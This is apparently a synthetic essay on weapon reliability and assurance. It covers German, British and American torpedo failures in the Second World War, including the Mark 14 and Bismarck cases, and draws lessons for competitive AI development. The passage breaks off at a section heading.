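# Weapon reliability and military competition: historical cases and what they imply for AI races

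## What weapon reliability is, and how it could decide a contest

Weapon reliability is the probability that a weapon works as its designers intended when used under stated conditions. Engineers have treated it as a subject of its own since the Second World War, when several armed forces fought with weapons that had excellent specifications but failed in combat. The best-known example is probably the American Mark 14 torpedo, which often ran underneath its target or hit it without exploding.

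If failures like these lose battles, and perhaps wars, then rivals should spend heavily on assurance, the testing, inspection, failure reporting and repair that give justified confidence in reliability and safety. But assurance takes time, and a rival can use that time to get ahead. Does competition lead rivals to do more assurance, or to cut it to gain speed?

Many writers on AI expect competing companies to cut back on safety, an argument called the "race to the bottom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one company reducing its safety testing to release sooner, and the others reducing theirs to keep up. All of them end up with less safety than they wanted and in roughly the same positions in the race.

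The pressure may be worse between states, because no regulator stands above them and each may fear that the other will gain a decisive lead, a worry central to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Formal models, such as the one in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), try to identify when the pressure is strong or weak. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that liability and the usefulness of reliable systems can change the outcome. According to a comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident for fear of the backlash.

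Armed forces feel both pulls. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, points out that militaries want systems they can trust, and often build them sturdier than the commercial equivalent, but warns that a rush to field AI could still end in accident-prone weapons. Scharre's example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and that hazard caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. (The manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case is better evidence about haste than about rivalry.)

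In its January AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) told commanders that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", and listed test and evaluation among the blockers to eliminate. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reported a speech in which Secretary Pete Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks".

### Capability, reliability, availability, safety

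A hand grenade can illustrate the difference between capability, reliability and availability. According to FAS's *M67 Fragmentation Hand Grenade*, an average soldier can throw the standard American model 40 metres, and its fragments cause casualties within 15 metres and kill within 5. Those numbers describe its capability, which is what a weapon can do when everything in it works. Reliability is the chance that the grenade goes off when it should, four or five seconds after the throw. Availability is the share of the unit's grenades that are fit to throw at a given time, which falls if a leaking storeroom damages some of them.

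A grenade that lands and doesn't explode is a dud. One that explodes too early, say in the soldier's hand, is a premature. Safety means freedom from unintended harm, including harm to people other than the enemy. A premature causes such harm at once, while a dud may cause it ten years later, when a farmer's plough hits it. A weapon can also be safe without being reliable, or reliable without being safe. A grenade full of sand is safe but never works, and one that always explodes on time is still dangerous if its pin snags on clothing.

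The official definitions are close to these. The Department of Defense's *DOD Guide for Achieving Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability* (2005) adds a specified period of time to the definition of reliability, and defines availability as readiness at an unpredictable moment. Any such definition depends heavily on the "stated conditions". Anderson (1960), speaking for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber and missile force, complained in *What Reliability Means to SAC* that a missile developed in Florida and demonstrated in California did not give a true measure of one based in Wyoming. This is the argument for operational tests, in which ordinary crews use the weapon as issued, in conditions close to war.

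The Air Force Systems Command's *Weapon System Effectiveness Industry Advisory Committee (WSEIAC) Final Summary Report* (1965) treated effectiveness as a function of availability, dependability (the state of the system during the mission) and capability. In the simplest case, effectiveness is the product of the three. Suppose two sides have 100 missiles each. On the first side, 70% of the missiles are ready, 60% of those work, and 90% of those that work destroy their targets, which comes to about 38 targets. On the second side, 90% are ready, 90% of those work, and 60% of those that work destroy their targets, which comes to about 49. Comparing only capability, 90% against 60%, would wrongly favor the first side.

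Reliability mostly benefits a weapon's owner, who fights less effectively when the weapon fails. Safety may mostly benefit other people, in which case the owner has less reason to pay for it. For example, under *MIL-DTL-70507A (AR)*, a US Army specification for an artillery shell that carries grenades, the first production sample fails its firing test if a single shell bursts prematurely, which can kill the gun crew. It fails for unexploded ordnance only if more than 1% of the grenades are left unexploded on the ground. A 1% dud rate hardly affects the gunners, but a bombardment that scatters 100,000 grenades at that rate leaves 1,000 of them for whoever lives there afterwards. Such damage to people other than the party whose product failed is called external harm.

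The two interests do overlap. A better fuze leaves fewer unexploded shells, which helps both the gunner and the farmer who later works the land, until further improvements are too small for the gunner to notice. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also argues that lower safety thresholds for military AI would harm the country that fields it. If that is right, the country has a selfish reason to care about safety.

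### Why good parts make a bad weapon

Most weapons work only if a whole chain of things goes right. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces the mathematics to the German team behind the V-1 flying bomb, who built what was probably the first reliability model. If a system needs all of its $n$ parts, and they fail independently, then its reliability is the product of theirs:

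$$R = R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n$$

A torpedo must leave the tube, hold its depth, hold its course, trigger its exploder (the device that sets off the warhead) and detonate. If each step works 90% of the time, the torpedo works about 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). For the torpedo to work 90% of the time, each step must work about 98% of the time.

People who set requirements one at a time can badly misjudge their combined effect. The Air Force Systems Command committee combined the minimum figures in one recent statement of requirements and found that a system could meet them all and still work less than 4 times in 100.

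One fault in a chain can also hide another. If a torpedo runs too deep to hit its target, its exploder is never tested, so a navy can fix the depth problem and only then discover that the exploder is also faulty.

One way to compensate for low reliability is to fire more shots. If each shot succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent shots at a target give at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Anderson worked an example in which the Strategic Air Command had to destroy 200 targets with 95% probability each, and one delivered warhead was enough per target. That took 400 surviving missiles at 80% reliability and 1,200 at 40%, so halving the reliability tripled the number needed. The total force would have had to be larger still, since Anderson expected the enemy's first strike to destroy most missiles. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If every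 missile has the same design fault, all six fired at a target fail together, and the extra five provide no protection against failure.

### What a small test can show

Complex weapons are expensive, so their owners test few of them. Suppose a navy fires ten torpedoes and all ten explode. If the true failure rate is $p$, a run of $n$ clean shots has probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves standing at 95% confidence:

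$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For ten shots the exact answer is 26%, so a weapon that fires ten times without a failure could still fail about one time in four. The shortcut, known as the "rule of three", gives 30% and becomes more accurate as $n$ grows. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 shots without a failure. The statistician Hanley published the rule in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons, who are also tempted to read a clean record as proof of safety.

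Mixed results are hardly more informative. Using Anderson's method, five successes in ten firings give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the true reliability, and ten in twenty give 27% to 73%. Anderson also calculated how this uncertainty affects the number of shots needed. A missile that really is 40% reliable needs six shots per target for a 95% chance of success. If the 40% is only a measurement from 20 firings, a cautious planner has to assume 25%, and then needs ten. Anderson thought that confidence in the estimate can matter more than reliability itself. Planners can allow for a weapon's poor reliability only if they know about it, and a plan that wrongly assumes the weapon is good will fail.

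These bounds assume that the tester knows nothing else, which is rarely true. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* for combining the test with earlier evidence, and warn that a deliberately pessimistic bound can lead to bad decisions later. Ten shots without a failure are stronger evidence of reliability for a small modification of a proven torpedo than for a new design. But prior knowledge about a new exploder is often just its designers' good opinion of it.

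### What it means for reliability to decide something

Reliability decided a contest if giving the side with the faulty weapon a working one, with everything else equal, would have changed the result or its date. "Working" has to mean meeting a realistic standard, such as what comparable weapons of the time achieved, because no weapon works every time.

Whether reliability decides a contest depends heavily on the scale of the contest. If a bomb goes through a ship's side without exploding and the ship survives, reliability decided that engagement. It decided the campaign only if enough ships survived this way to change who controlled the sea. It is harder still for reliability to decide the war, since a side with far more factories and men may win anyway, some months later. Such a delay still matters, because extra months of war kill people and can change where the armies stand at the end.

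The weak point of any such argument is that it holds everything else equal. An enemy that started losing ships to working bombs would have moved the rest or defended them differently. So judgements about single engagements deserve a fair amount of trust, those about campaigns deserve less, and those about whole wars are very uncertain.

### When competition rewards assurance

Commercial markets are the clearest case of rivalry improving reliability. According to the Department of Defense's 1998 handbook, American manufacturers lost customers to foreign rivals, improved the quality and reliability of their products largely in response, and won buyers back. Selection worked here, meaning that competition removed or changed what performed badly. A buyer whose car breaks down notices, knows who made it and buys another brand next time, and the maker can improve next year's model before it goes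 bankrupt.

For weapons, each of those links can break. Competition rewards assurance only if

- someone sees the failure,
- someone traces it to the weapon,
- the failure hurts the side that fields the weapon, and
- that side can fix it in time.

In peacetime, militaries have few chances to see their weapons fail. They get more in war, when a failure can do serious harm. Scharre observes that militaries lack the direct feedback on performance that companies get from a market. Many weapons are also what the Air Force Systems Command committee called "one shot" devices, which crews cannot try out and adjust in the field.

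It is easier to see that a weapon missed than to work out why. The crew may have aimed badly or the target may have turned, and the officers who approved the weapon have reasons to prefer those explanations. Small samples add to the difficulty, since a few misses in a row are weak evidence that a weapon is unreliable.

The harm to the owner also has to be large enough to stand out from the many accidents that armed forces already tolerate. By Scharre's figures, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the services, and the military regarded this as normal. If a force tolerates such losses among its own people, it will probably do even less about harm to strangers.

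Anderson told the missile makers in 1960 that improving reliability after a system reaches the field is usually very expensive and complicated. Software may be different. The Department of War's strategy shows impatience with testing, but it also calls for gathering operators' feedback within days and sending out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. That could make repairs much quicker than they ever were for torpedoes. But the strategy also calls for putting the newest AI models in service within 30 days of their public release, and each new model partly resets the count of trials without a failure. Fast updates should catch failures that happen every week, but they will do much less about one that happens once in a thousand uses.

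### The famous cases are a biased sample

Historians remember the Mark 14 torpedo because it failed. The other well-known cases of unreliable weapons were recorded for the same reason, so they cannot show how often weapons fail in general. A less obvious bias is that most of these failures were eventually diagnosed. A fault that stayed hidden until the weapon was scrapped left no record, so the famous cases tend to overstate how well armed forces find their mistakes.

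The Department of Defense's 2005 guide cites operational tests of a set of American systems, of which 41% met their reliability requirements in 1985–1990 and only 20% in 1996–2000. A system that missed its requirement would not necessarily have failed in battle, and some of the requirements were unrealistic. Still, disappointing reliability seems to have been common. The department found that the causes included too little testing time and samples that were too small.

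Comparing two periods can't establish that losing a rival caused the decline, even though the Soviet Union collapsed between them. There may be a more direct cause. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) reports that the Pentagon and the services lost much of their reliability engineering expertise in the 1990s, when, by some observers' account, officials believed that less oversight of contractors would produce better weapons.

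## German and British torpedo failures, 1939–1942

The German torpedo failures at the start of the Second World War are unusually well documented because the navy put its own torpedo officials on trial. *Wolves Without Teeth* (Wright, 2010) uses the court-martial file and the U-boat command's war diary to reconstruct the failures, and argues that they kept Germany from succeeding when it had its best chance in the Atlantic. The British also had trouble with a magnetic exploder, but one aircraft carrier stopped using it within an afternoon.

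### How a torpedo kept its depth and exploded

A torpedo of the period controlled its depth with a pair of rudders linked to a diaphragm. The diaphragm had seawater on one side and a spring and a sealed chamber of air on the other. The crew set the spring for the depth they wanted. If the torpedo went too deep, the water pressed harder on the diaphragm, which moved the rudders and brought the torpedo back up. A pendulum corrected the tilt of the nose.

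The mechanism measured depth by comparing the water pressure with the air pressure in the chamber, so the chamber had to stay at sea-level atmospheric pressure. Seawater adds about one atmosphere of pressure every ten metres. If air leaked in and raised the chamber's pressure by a fifth of an atmosphere, the torpedo ran two metres too deep.

A contact exploder sets off the warhead when the torpedo hits the hull. The German one had metal whiskers on the nose, which passed the blow through levers and a long, thin rod to the detonator. If the torpedo struck at a shallow angle, the rod could bend and fail to set off the detonator. The navy had asked for an exploder that worked at any angle down to 21 degrees.

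A magnetic exploder can detonate a torpedo without touching the ship. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, so a coil in the torpedo's nose produces a small current as the torpedo passes underneath, and that current triggers the warhead. Navies wanted this because large warships had armour along their sides but not under their keels. An explosion below the keel creates a bubble of gas that lifts the middle of the ship, then collapses and lets it drop. This bends the keel one way and then the other, and may break it. According to Nedelchev's *The Norwegian Operation and the Torpedo Crisis*, German doctrine between the wars called for a torpedo that could break even a battleship's keel with one shot.

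The exploder had to detect a small change in a magnetic field that also varies from place to place. German crews adjusted it using a chart of magnetic zones, and an error of 30 miles in the boat's position could put it in the wrong zone. The chart also did not account for iron ore, volcanic rock or magnetic storms. Exploders went off early if they were too sensitive for their surroundings and failed to go off if they were not sensitive enough.

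Errors in depth made this worse, because a ship's magnetic field weakens with distance. The British also began degaussing their ships (reducing their magnetism), after which the exploder might work only within 60 to 90 centimetres of the hull. German officials had assumed that a magnetic torpedo could run a metre or two too deep without much harm, so they gave little attention to depth.

### What the torpedo offices knew before the war

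The navy approved its contact exploder in 1928 after two test shots at a hanging plate. Both torpedoes exploded, although both missed the plate and glanced off a beam. Even two perfect shots would have proved very little, because by the formula in the previous section they would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%. Tests in 1938 showed that if the torpedo rolled by ten degrees, the exploder worked reliably only at angles above 50 degrees. Officials approved a steel nose tip as a remedy without testing it.

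The German navy tested magnetic exploders by passing each one through a strong magnetic field and accepting those that reacted. This didn't show whether an exploder would react at the right moment under a ship. Two live shots at old ships worked, but in very controlled conditions. The navy held no live trials in the open sea, partly because each one would have destroyed a torpedo costing about 30,000 Reichsmarks. In practice shoots, crews used dummy warheads so they could recover the torpedoes and fire them again. This saved money but couldn't show whether a live warhead would have gone off.

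The navy's torpedo testers knew about the depth fault before the war. In December 1936 the Torpedo Testing Institute fired torpedoes through nets and found that one set to run at four metres ran at 6.5. The institute designed a new spring, and its superiors agreed to make installation a top priority, but the written order required it only "when possible". The first torpedoes with the new spring appeared in January 1939. In May, more net shots showed that the spring hadn't fixed the problem.

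Rear Admiral Oskar Wehr, who ran the institute, did not pass this on to his superiors at the Torpedo Inspectorate. He later said that depth hardly mattered if the magnetic exploder worked, and that reporting a fault without a remedy would hurt morale. Wright blames Wehr for much of the depth problem, but mostly blames the exploder problem on the naval high command, which had refused to provide ships for tests in high seas.

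More realistic testing helped where the German navy tried it. In February 1938 it fired 27 torpedoes that its ships had brought back from the Spanish Civil War, and 74% of the shots failed. Most failures were in the engines, which engineers then improved. But the trial used dummy warheads and had no net to measure depth properly, so the two worst faults remained. Wehr complained that the trial report had given the fleet the impression that its torpedoes were unreliable.

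### Nine months of changing orders

On 14 September 1939 the submarine U-39 fired three magnetic torpedoes at the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal*. All three exploded early, and the carrier's escorts saw the plumes of water and sank U-39. Six days later two more premature explosions led destroyers to U-27, which they also sank. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, reacted quickly, but each time he changed the orders, another fault appeared.

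| Date | Order | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 1939 | Contact only | Prematures had damaged U-27 |
| 2 October | Contact only | A new switch let crews change the setting at sea |
| Later in October | Magnetic allowed | Engineers had rewired the torpedoes |
| 18 October | Contact only | U-46 reported seven failures in one night |
| 8 November | Magnetic allowed | Engineers had modified the exploder |
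| 11 April 1940 | Mostly contact in the far north | Prematures off Norway |
| 17 April | Magnetic, except in narrow fjords | Contact torpedoes were probably running too deep |
| 1 June | Contact only | All five of U-37's first shots had failed |

The switch to contact firing in October should have made depth the most urgent question, because a contact torpedo that runs under a ship does not explode. Officials from all the torpedo offices met on 8 October, but nobody who knew about the depth-keeping fault mentioned it. Afterwards, a senior officer of the Inspectorate asked Wehr whether the depth-keeping was in order, and Wehr asked what could be wrong with it. A more junior officer, August Kattentidt, finally bypassed Wehr. On 20 October the Inspectorate told Dönitz that torpedoes could run two metres too deep.

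Crews could partly compensate for torpedoes running too deep by setting them shallower. But a torpedo set shallower than three metres risked breaking the surface, so U-boats could no longer attack ships with a draught of less than five metres. These included destroyers, the ships most likely to be hunting U-boats.

The contact exploder was faulty too. On 30 October U-56 fired at the battleship *Nelson*, and the submarine's crew heard torpedoes hit the hull without exploding. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, was aboard the *Nelson*. Two hits might not have sunk a battleship, and we can't know what Churchill's death would have changed. Dönitz wrote in the war diary the next day that "at least 30% of the torpedoes are duds", a figure that included those that exploded in the wrong place.

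### Norway, April 1940

Germany invaded Norway on 9 April 1940 and used its U-boats to protect the landings from the Royal Navy. The U-boats made 38 attacks: four on battleships, fourteen on cruisers, ten on destroyers and ten on transports. The ocean-going boats sank one freighter.

The worst disappointment was probably on 15 April, when Günther Prien, Germany's most famous U-boat commander, found British transports at anchor, unloading troops. Prien fired four torpedoes without result. A crewman had set a switch wrongly, so Prien checked the next four himself. One veered off and hit a cliff, and the others failed to explode. Tests that week showed that the electric torpedo could run 2.7 metres too deep, so they had probably passed under the ships. Four days later Prien attacked the battleship *Warspite* and failed again. When a convoy passed soon afterwards, he let it go because he had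 lost faith in the torpedoes.

Dönitz believed that working torpedoes would have sunk at least one battleship, seven cruisers, seven destroyers and five transports. Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, had a different assessment inserted into the war diary. According to it, torpedoes had failed no more often than usual, and the poor results were due mainly to ordinary misses caused by long ranges, fast targets and strong escorts.

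Raeder's version is partly right. Between mid-November 1939 and March 1940, 45% of U-boat shots hit, 29% missed and 26% failed for technical reasons. Nedelchev puts the failure rate off Norway at 30–35%. That rise is too small to explain why the hits almost disappeared, so the difficult conditions must have mattered. But a torpedo that passes under a ship looks like a miss, so Raeder's "misses" probably included many torpedoes that ran too deep. Bad aim also doesn't explain the failure of Prien's second salvo, which he fired at anchored ships.

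British submarines, which used a simpler contact exploder, sank eighteen merchant ships in the same campaign. This is only weak evidence about the weapons, because the British had easier targets. Germany won Norway despite its torpedo failures, although better torpedoes would probably have changed several engagements and spared its troops some hard fighting.

### The inquiry and the last fault

Raeder appointed a commission on 20 April. By 1 May tests had confirmed that the contact exploder often failed, and Dönitz learned that the navy had approved it on the basis of two shots. The war diary calls this way of working "criminal". In December 1941 a court convicted Wehr and two scientists. Each served about six months, and both scientists then returned to weapons work.

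The trial did not cause the main repairs, which came in the spring and summer of 1940. Engineers improved the contact exploder and the depth gear, and Dönitz abandoned the magnetic setting. The Germans also captured twelve torpedoes when the British submarine HMS *Seal* surrendered in May. Historians disagree about how much these helped. Clay Blair writes that copying the British exploder solved the problem, whereas Eberhard Rössler found that the copy made German torpedoes so nose-heavy that the navy dropped it and kept only the principle.

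The results improved at once. After switching to contact firing, U-37 finished its patrol with ten ships sunk, several of them by gunfire.

One depth fault remained. At the end of January 1942, the crew of U-94 made an unscheduled inspection of their torpedoes on the way home and found too much pressure in the chamber that held the depth gear. Submerged U-boats regularly released compressed air inside the hull, and some of it had leaked into the chamber. According to Nedelchev, a check of the boats in port found the same problem in half their torpedoes. The leak would have been worst off Norway, where crews stayed under water for up to 20 hours a day.

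Tests on a range were unlikely to reveal this problem, because the torpedoes hadn't spent weeks inside a submarine. Dönitz similarly concluded in the war diary that trials can hardly reproduce the conditions of a real patrol.

The navy found some faults much sooner than others. Crews saw and heard the premature explosions, and the Inspectorate was investigating them within two weeks of the war's start. Deep running left no trace, so the navy did not find its last cause until 29 months into the war. It had no dependable magnetic exploder until the winter of 1942–43.

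### *Sheffield* and *Bismarck*, 26 May 1941

In May 1941 the German battleship *Bismarck* was heading for France, where German bombers could protect it. The British battleships were too far behind to catch it unless aircraft from the carrier *Ark Royal* slowed it. Vice-Admiral James Somerville, who commanded the carrier's force, described the attempt in a despatch published by The London Gazette (1947).

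Somerville had sent the cruiser *Sheffield* ahead to follow *Bismarck*, but the airmen didn't know. At 15:50 they attacked *Sheffield* through cloud and dropped eleven torpedoes with magnetic exploders. Two exploded on hitting the water and three more while crossing the ship's wake. *Sheffield* dodged the rest. The torpedoes' unreliability may have protected *Sheffield*, since the two that exploded on hitting the water might otherwise have hit her.

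The aircraft returned to the carrier at 17:20. A second strike of fifteen took off at 19:15, this time with contact exploders on its torpedoes because of the earlier failures. Thirteen crews dropped their torpedoes at *Bismarck*. The London Gazette account lists one definite hit amidships and a probable second hit aft. The second hit jammed the rudders, and British ships sank *Bismarck* the next morning.

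Five premature explosions among eleven torpedoes is a small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 77%. But the carrier could easily switch to another type of exploder it had on board, and even a 17% failure rate was reason enough to do so. The switch may well have decided the engagement. If the magnetic exploders had failed at the same rate in the evening, the torpedo that hit the rudders would have had a nearly even chance of exploding early. It was too dark for another attack that day, and the commander-in-chief had warned that his flagship would have to turn back for fuel at midnight if *Bismarck* kept its speed.

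The British had an unusual advantage, in that the target was friendly and its crew saw exactly what the torpedoes did. An enemy crew would not have reported it to them. Still, Dönitz had also ordered a change within days of the first German reports. The bigger difference was that the British contact exploder worked. As Wright explains, the Admiralty had decided years earlier that magnetic firing depended on too many variables, and had concentrated on perfecting the contact type. (It clearly hadn't given up the magnetic kind altogether, and by May 1941 Britain had been at war for twenty months.)

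### Did the faults cost Germany its chance in the Atlantic?

Wright argues that German torpedoes were at their worst in the first years of the war, when Allied defences against submarines were weakest. By the time the torpedoes were fully reliable, in the spring of 1943, the defences had improved, and Germany lost 41 boats that May. Wright leaves open whether Germany could have won the Atlantic campaign, but holds that its chances depended partly on fixing the torpedoes in time.

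The firing reports allow a rough estimate of how many hits the faults prevented. Of 365 shots between mid-November 1939 and March 1940, 163 hit, 107 missed and 95 failed. If the failed torpedoes had worked and hit as often as the others, there would have been about 220 hits, or 35% more. If half the recorded misses were really torpedoes that ran too deep, the figure rises to about 275, or 69% more.

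But Germany had few U-boats. Dönitz thought he needed 300 to defeat Britain, and he started the war with 46 ready for action, of which 22 were suitable for the Atlantic. By the estimate above, reliable torpedoes would have made those 22 as effective as about 30 to 37 boats with the actual torpedoes. They would also have saved some boats, since premature explosions gave away at least U-39 and U-27, and each loss mattered more in such a small fleet. Even so, the shortage of boats seems to have been a much bigger problem than the faulty torpedoes.

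The U-boats' results also rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with torpedoes. From late May to the end of 1940, after the switch to contact firing, they sank 312 ships in the North Atlantic, totalling about 1.6 million tons. Between January and August 1942 they sank 609 ships, or about 3.1 million tons, still without a usable magnetic exploder. French ports shortened their voyages in 1940, codebreakers steered convoys away from them in late 1941, and American ships sailed alone past lit-up cities in early 1942.

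Wright's strongest claim is about that last period, when Reinhard Hardegen, one of the most successful commanders off the American coast, used about two torpedoes for every ship he sank with them. Wright suggests that a working magnetic exploder could have doubled the number of ships sunk. In a study of 816 hits in the first half of 1942, only 40% of the ships hit sank after a single torpedo, which gives this suggestion some support.

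This compares the German torpedo with one that had a reliable magnetic exploder, which no navy had. The British magnetic exploder had failed against *Sheffield*, and the American one would soon prove unreliable too. A fairer standard is a good contact exploder with accurate depth gear, and Germany had most of that by the summer of 1940. By that standard, the defects did the most damage in the first nine months of the war, when Germany had few U-boats at sea to benefit from a better torpedo.

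## The American Mark 14 torpedo, 1941–1943

When the United States entered the war in December 1941, its submarines carried the Mark 14 torpedo, which could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots. Its exploder, the Mark 6, had both a magnetic and a contact trigger. The Mark 14 had the same three faults that Germany had struggled with in its own torpedoes two years earlier. It ran too deep, the magnetic trigger was unreliable, and the contact trigger often failed on a good hit. The navy took almost two years to find and fix all three.

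### One factory, one secret and two shots

From July 1923 until 1940, the Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed and built every new American torpedo. Milford writes in *Torpedoes Through the Thirties* that no other navy workshop or private company made even a part, which left Newport in a "complete competitive vacuum". NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, reports that political opposition delayed efforts to reopen a second factory, in Virginia, for eleven years.

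Newport had little money. The Naval Undersea Museum puts its development budget at about $50,000 a year, and each torpedo cost about $10,000, so destroying five in tests would have used up a year's budget. In a later article for the Naval Submarine League, Milford compares the value of one torpedo to a fighter aircraft's without its engine.

The magnetic trigger was also so secret that submarine crews did not know it existed. Rowland and Boyd tell this story in *Torpedoes*, a chapter of their official history of the Bureau of Ordnance, which oversaw the navy's weapons and Newport. The Bureau feared that foreign navies would find countermeasures, so it gave the fleet a matching exploder without the magnetic part and began to issue the magnetic version only in the summer of 1941. Britain, Germany and Italy all had magnetic exploders before the war, so the secrecy mostly kept the weapon from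 the people who could have found its faults.

In May 1926 Newport tested the exploder on the hull of an old submarine. Rowland and Boyd write that the first shot sank it, but another shot seems to have failed. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes photographs of two test shots, one that passed under the hull without exploding and one that sank it. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, also counts one failure in two shots. Newport did not fire another live torpedo with this exploder at a ship before the war.

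One success in two shots is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true reliability anywhere from about 1% to 99%, so the trial provided almost no information about how often the exploder would work. The Bureau still seems to have gained a great deal of confidence from it.

Newport did most of its later testing at a single magnetic latitude, but American submarines would do much of their fighting in the tropics. The Mark 6 responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field around a ship. Those changes are sharpest where the earth's field points steeply downward, as it does at Newport, and more gradual near the equator, where the field is almost level.

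In 1939, the Newport torpedo station reported that exploders were going off early for no known reason. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau of Ordnance that the engineers were not testing them properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

Matthews argues that the navy no longer needed such a complicated exploder. It had wanted one that could get beneath the protection of battleships, but by the 1930s its submarines were too slow to accompany the fleet and better suited to attacking merchant ships, which were fragile enough for a simple contact exploder. This is easier to see in hindsight, since the order that opened the campaign against Japanese shipping was not given until hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to HistoryNet.

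### How practice shots hid the depth error

Like the Germans, American crews practised with dummy warheads, which they called exercise heads. Each held liquid that the torpedo pumped out at the end of its run so that it would float. Exercise heads closely matched the warheads until the Bureau put more explosive in the warheads. A torpedo with a warhead was then heavier in the nose than the one Newport had tested, so it ran deeper.

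A second cause was a mistake about water pressure, which shows the true depth only if the torpedo is still. When the torpedo moves, the pressure differs from place to place along its hull. At the tip of the nose, the extra pressure is equivalent to an additional depth of

$$h = \frac{v^2}{2g}$$

where $v$ is the torpedo's speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. This comes to about 40 feet at 30 knots and 90 feet at 45 knots. Along the tapering tail, the pressure is instead lower than it would be in still water.

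Newport's designers had moved the depth gear from the front of the torpedo to the tail. There the gear measured too little pressure, as if the torpedo were too shallow, so it steered the torpedo down. The pressure error grows with the square of the speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

Newport's depth recorder should have caught this. But the recorder also measured water pressure, and it sat at a point in the exercise head where the pressure was too low by almost the same amount. The two instruments agreed with each other, and both were wrong. A check of the recorder in a tank would not have helped, because the water in a tank is not flowing past it. Newport did sometimes fire torpedoes through nets, which show the depth directly, but when the nets and the recorder disagreed, it trusted the recorder. (Nets hang crookedly in a current, so this wasn't absurd.)

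Fleet exercises did not reveal the error either. Crews set their practice torpedoes to pass under the target so that neither would be damaged, and nobody checked how far under they went. In a 1938 destroyer exercise off California, half of the torpedoes failed, and many surfaced with mud on their noses even though the water was 90 feet deep. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling than to the mud.

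### Running deep

On 24 December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired at four targets and missed them all. According to Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, it fired twelve torpedoes, the last four from a textbook position. On the same patrol *Sargo*'s captain had the torpedoes' magnetic triggers switched off, and got into considerable trouble for it.

The Bureau already had part of the explanation. Newport's tests in October 1941 had suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. In late January 1942 the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor to investigate, and the team blamed the crews. Matthews quotes a submarine staff officer who was there. By his account, the team's leader turned a gyroscope the wrong way round, apparently to see whether anyone would notice. The officer did notice, the leader pointed out no other fault, and the report still held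 the crews responsible. (The officer was hardly a neutral witness.)

Rear Admiral William Blandy, the head of the Bureau, then ordered new tests. They again showed a four-foot error, and at the end of April the Bureau told all the submarine forces about it.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in Western Australia, had the torpedoes tested on 20 June 1942. His men fired them through a fishing net and found that they ran about 11 feet deeper than set. The Bureau criticized the method, so Lockwood repeated the test and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, intervened, and on 1 August the Bureau conceded that the torpedoes ran ten feet too deep. By the time of the net tests, American submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat.

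Matthews relies here on a television documentary, which calls Lockwood's test the first controlled one since 1926. That overlooks the tests at Newport in 1941 and early 1942, which did measure the depth, though badly.

For the first repair, crews only had to set their torpedoes ten feet shallower. In late 1942 the navy began distributing kits that moved the pressure sensor inside the torpedo's midsection, where the pressure was close to its still-water value.

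### The magnetic exploder

The depth error had made the next fault, in the magnetic exploder, hard to detect. Early in 1942 the Bureau advised crews to set magnetic torpedoes to run ten feet below the target's keel. Because the torpedoes ran ten feet deeper than set, they passed twenty feet below the keel, where the exploder often did not react and an explosion did little damage. A captain who saw nothing happen couldn't tell whether the depth gear or the exploder had failed. Sometimes the errors cancelled out because a torpedo aimed at a ship's side ran underneath it and the magnetic trigger set it off there.

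Once the torpedoes ran shallower, they entered the ship's magnetic field from the side, and some exploded as much as 50 feet short. Submariners thought this happened to about 10% of their shots, but the Bureau analyzed the combat reports and put the figure at no more than 2%. The reports couldn't settle the matter, because a premature explosion seen through a periscope may look just like a hit.

Perhaps the worst case came on 9 April 1943, when the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. According to Cox, seven would have hit but exploded early, and the attack only lightly damaged one carrier. Lockwood, who by then commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, also had reports of premature explosions from decoded Japanese radio messages.

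The Bureau proposed adjustments, such as a longer run before the exploder armed itself and different settings for different latitudes. Nearly all the captains asked for permission to switch the magnetic trigger off, and their superiors refused. Some did it anyway once out of sight of land. According to Cox, they then exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to justify using more torpedoes on each. They would also have credited the magnetic trigger with hits made while it was off, so refusing permission probably made the Bureau's evidence worse.

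Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, agreed to Lockwood's request and had the magnetic triggers switched off on 24 June 1943. (Rowland and Boyd give the date as 24 July, but Milford and Cox give June.) In Australia, Lockwood's successor Ralph Christie kept them on until at least December. Christie had helped to develop the exploder in the 1920s and feared that if every command stopped using it, it would be abandoned for the rest of the war.

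### *Tinosa* and the contact exploder

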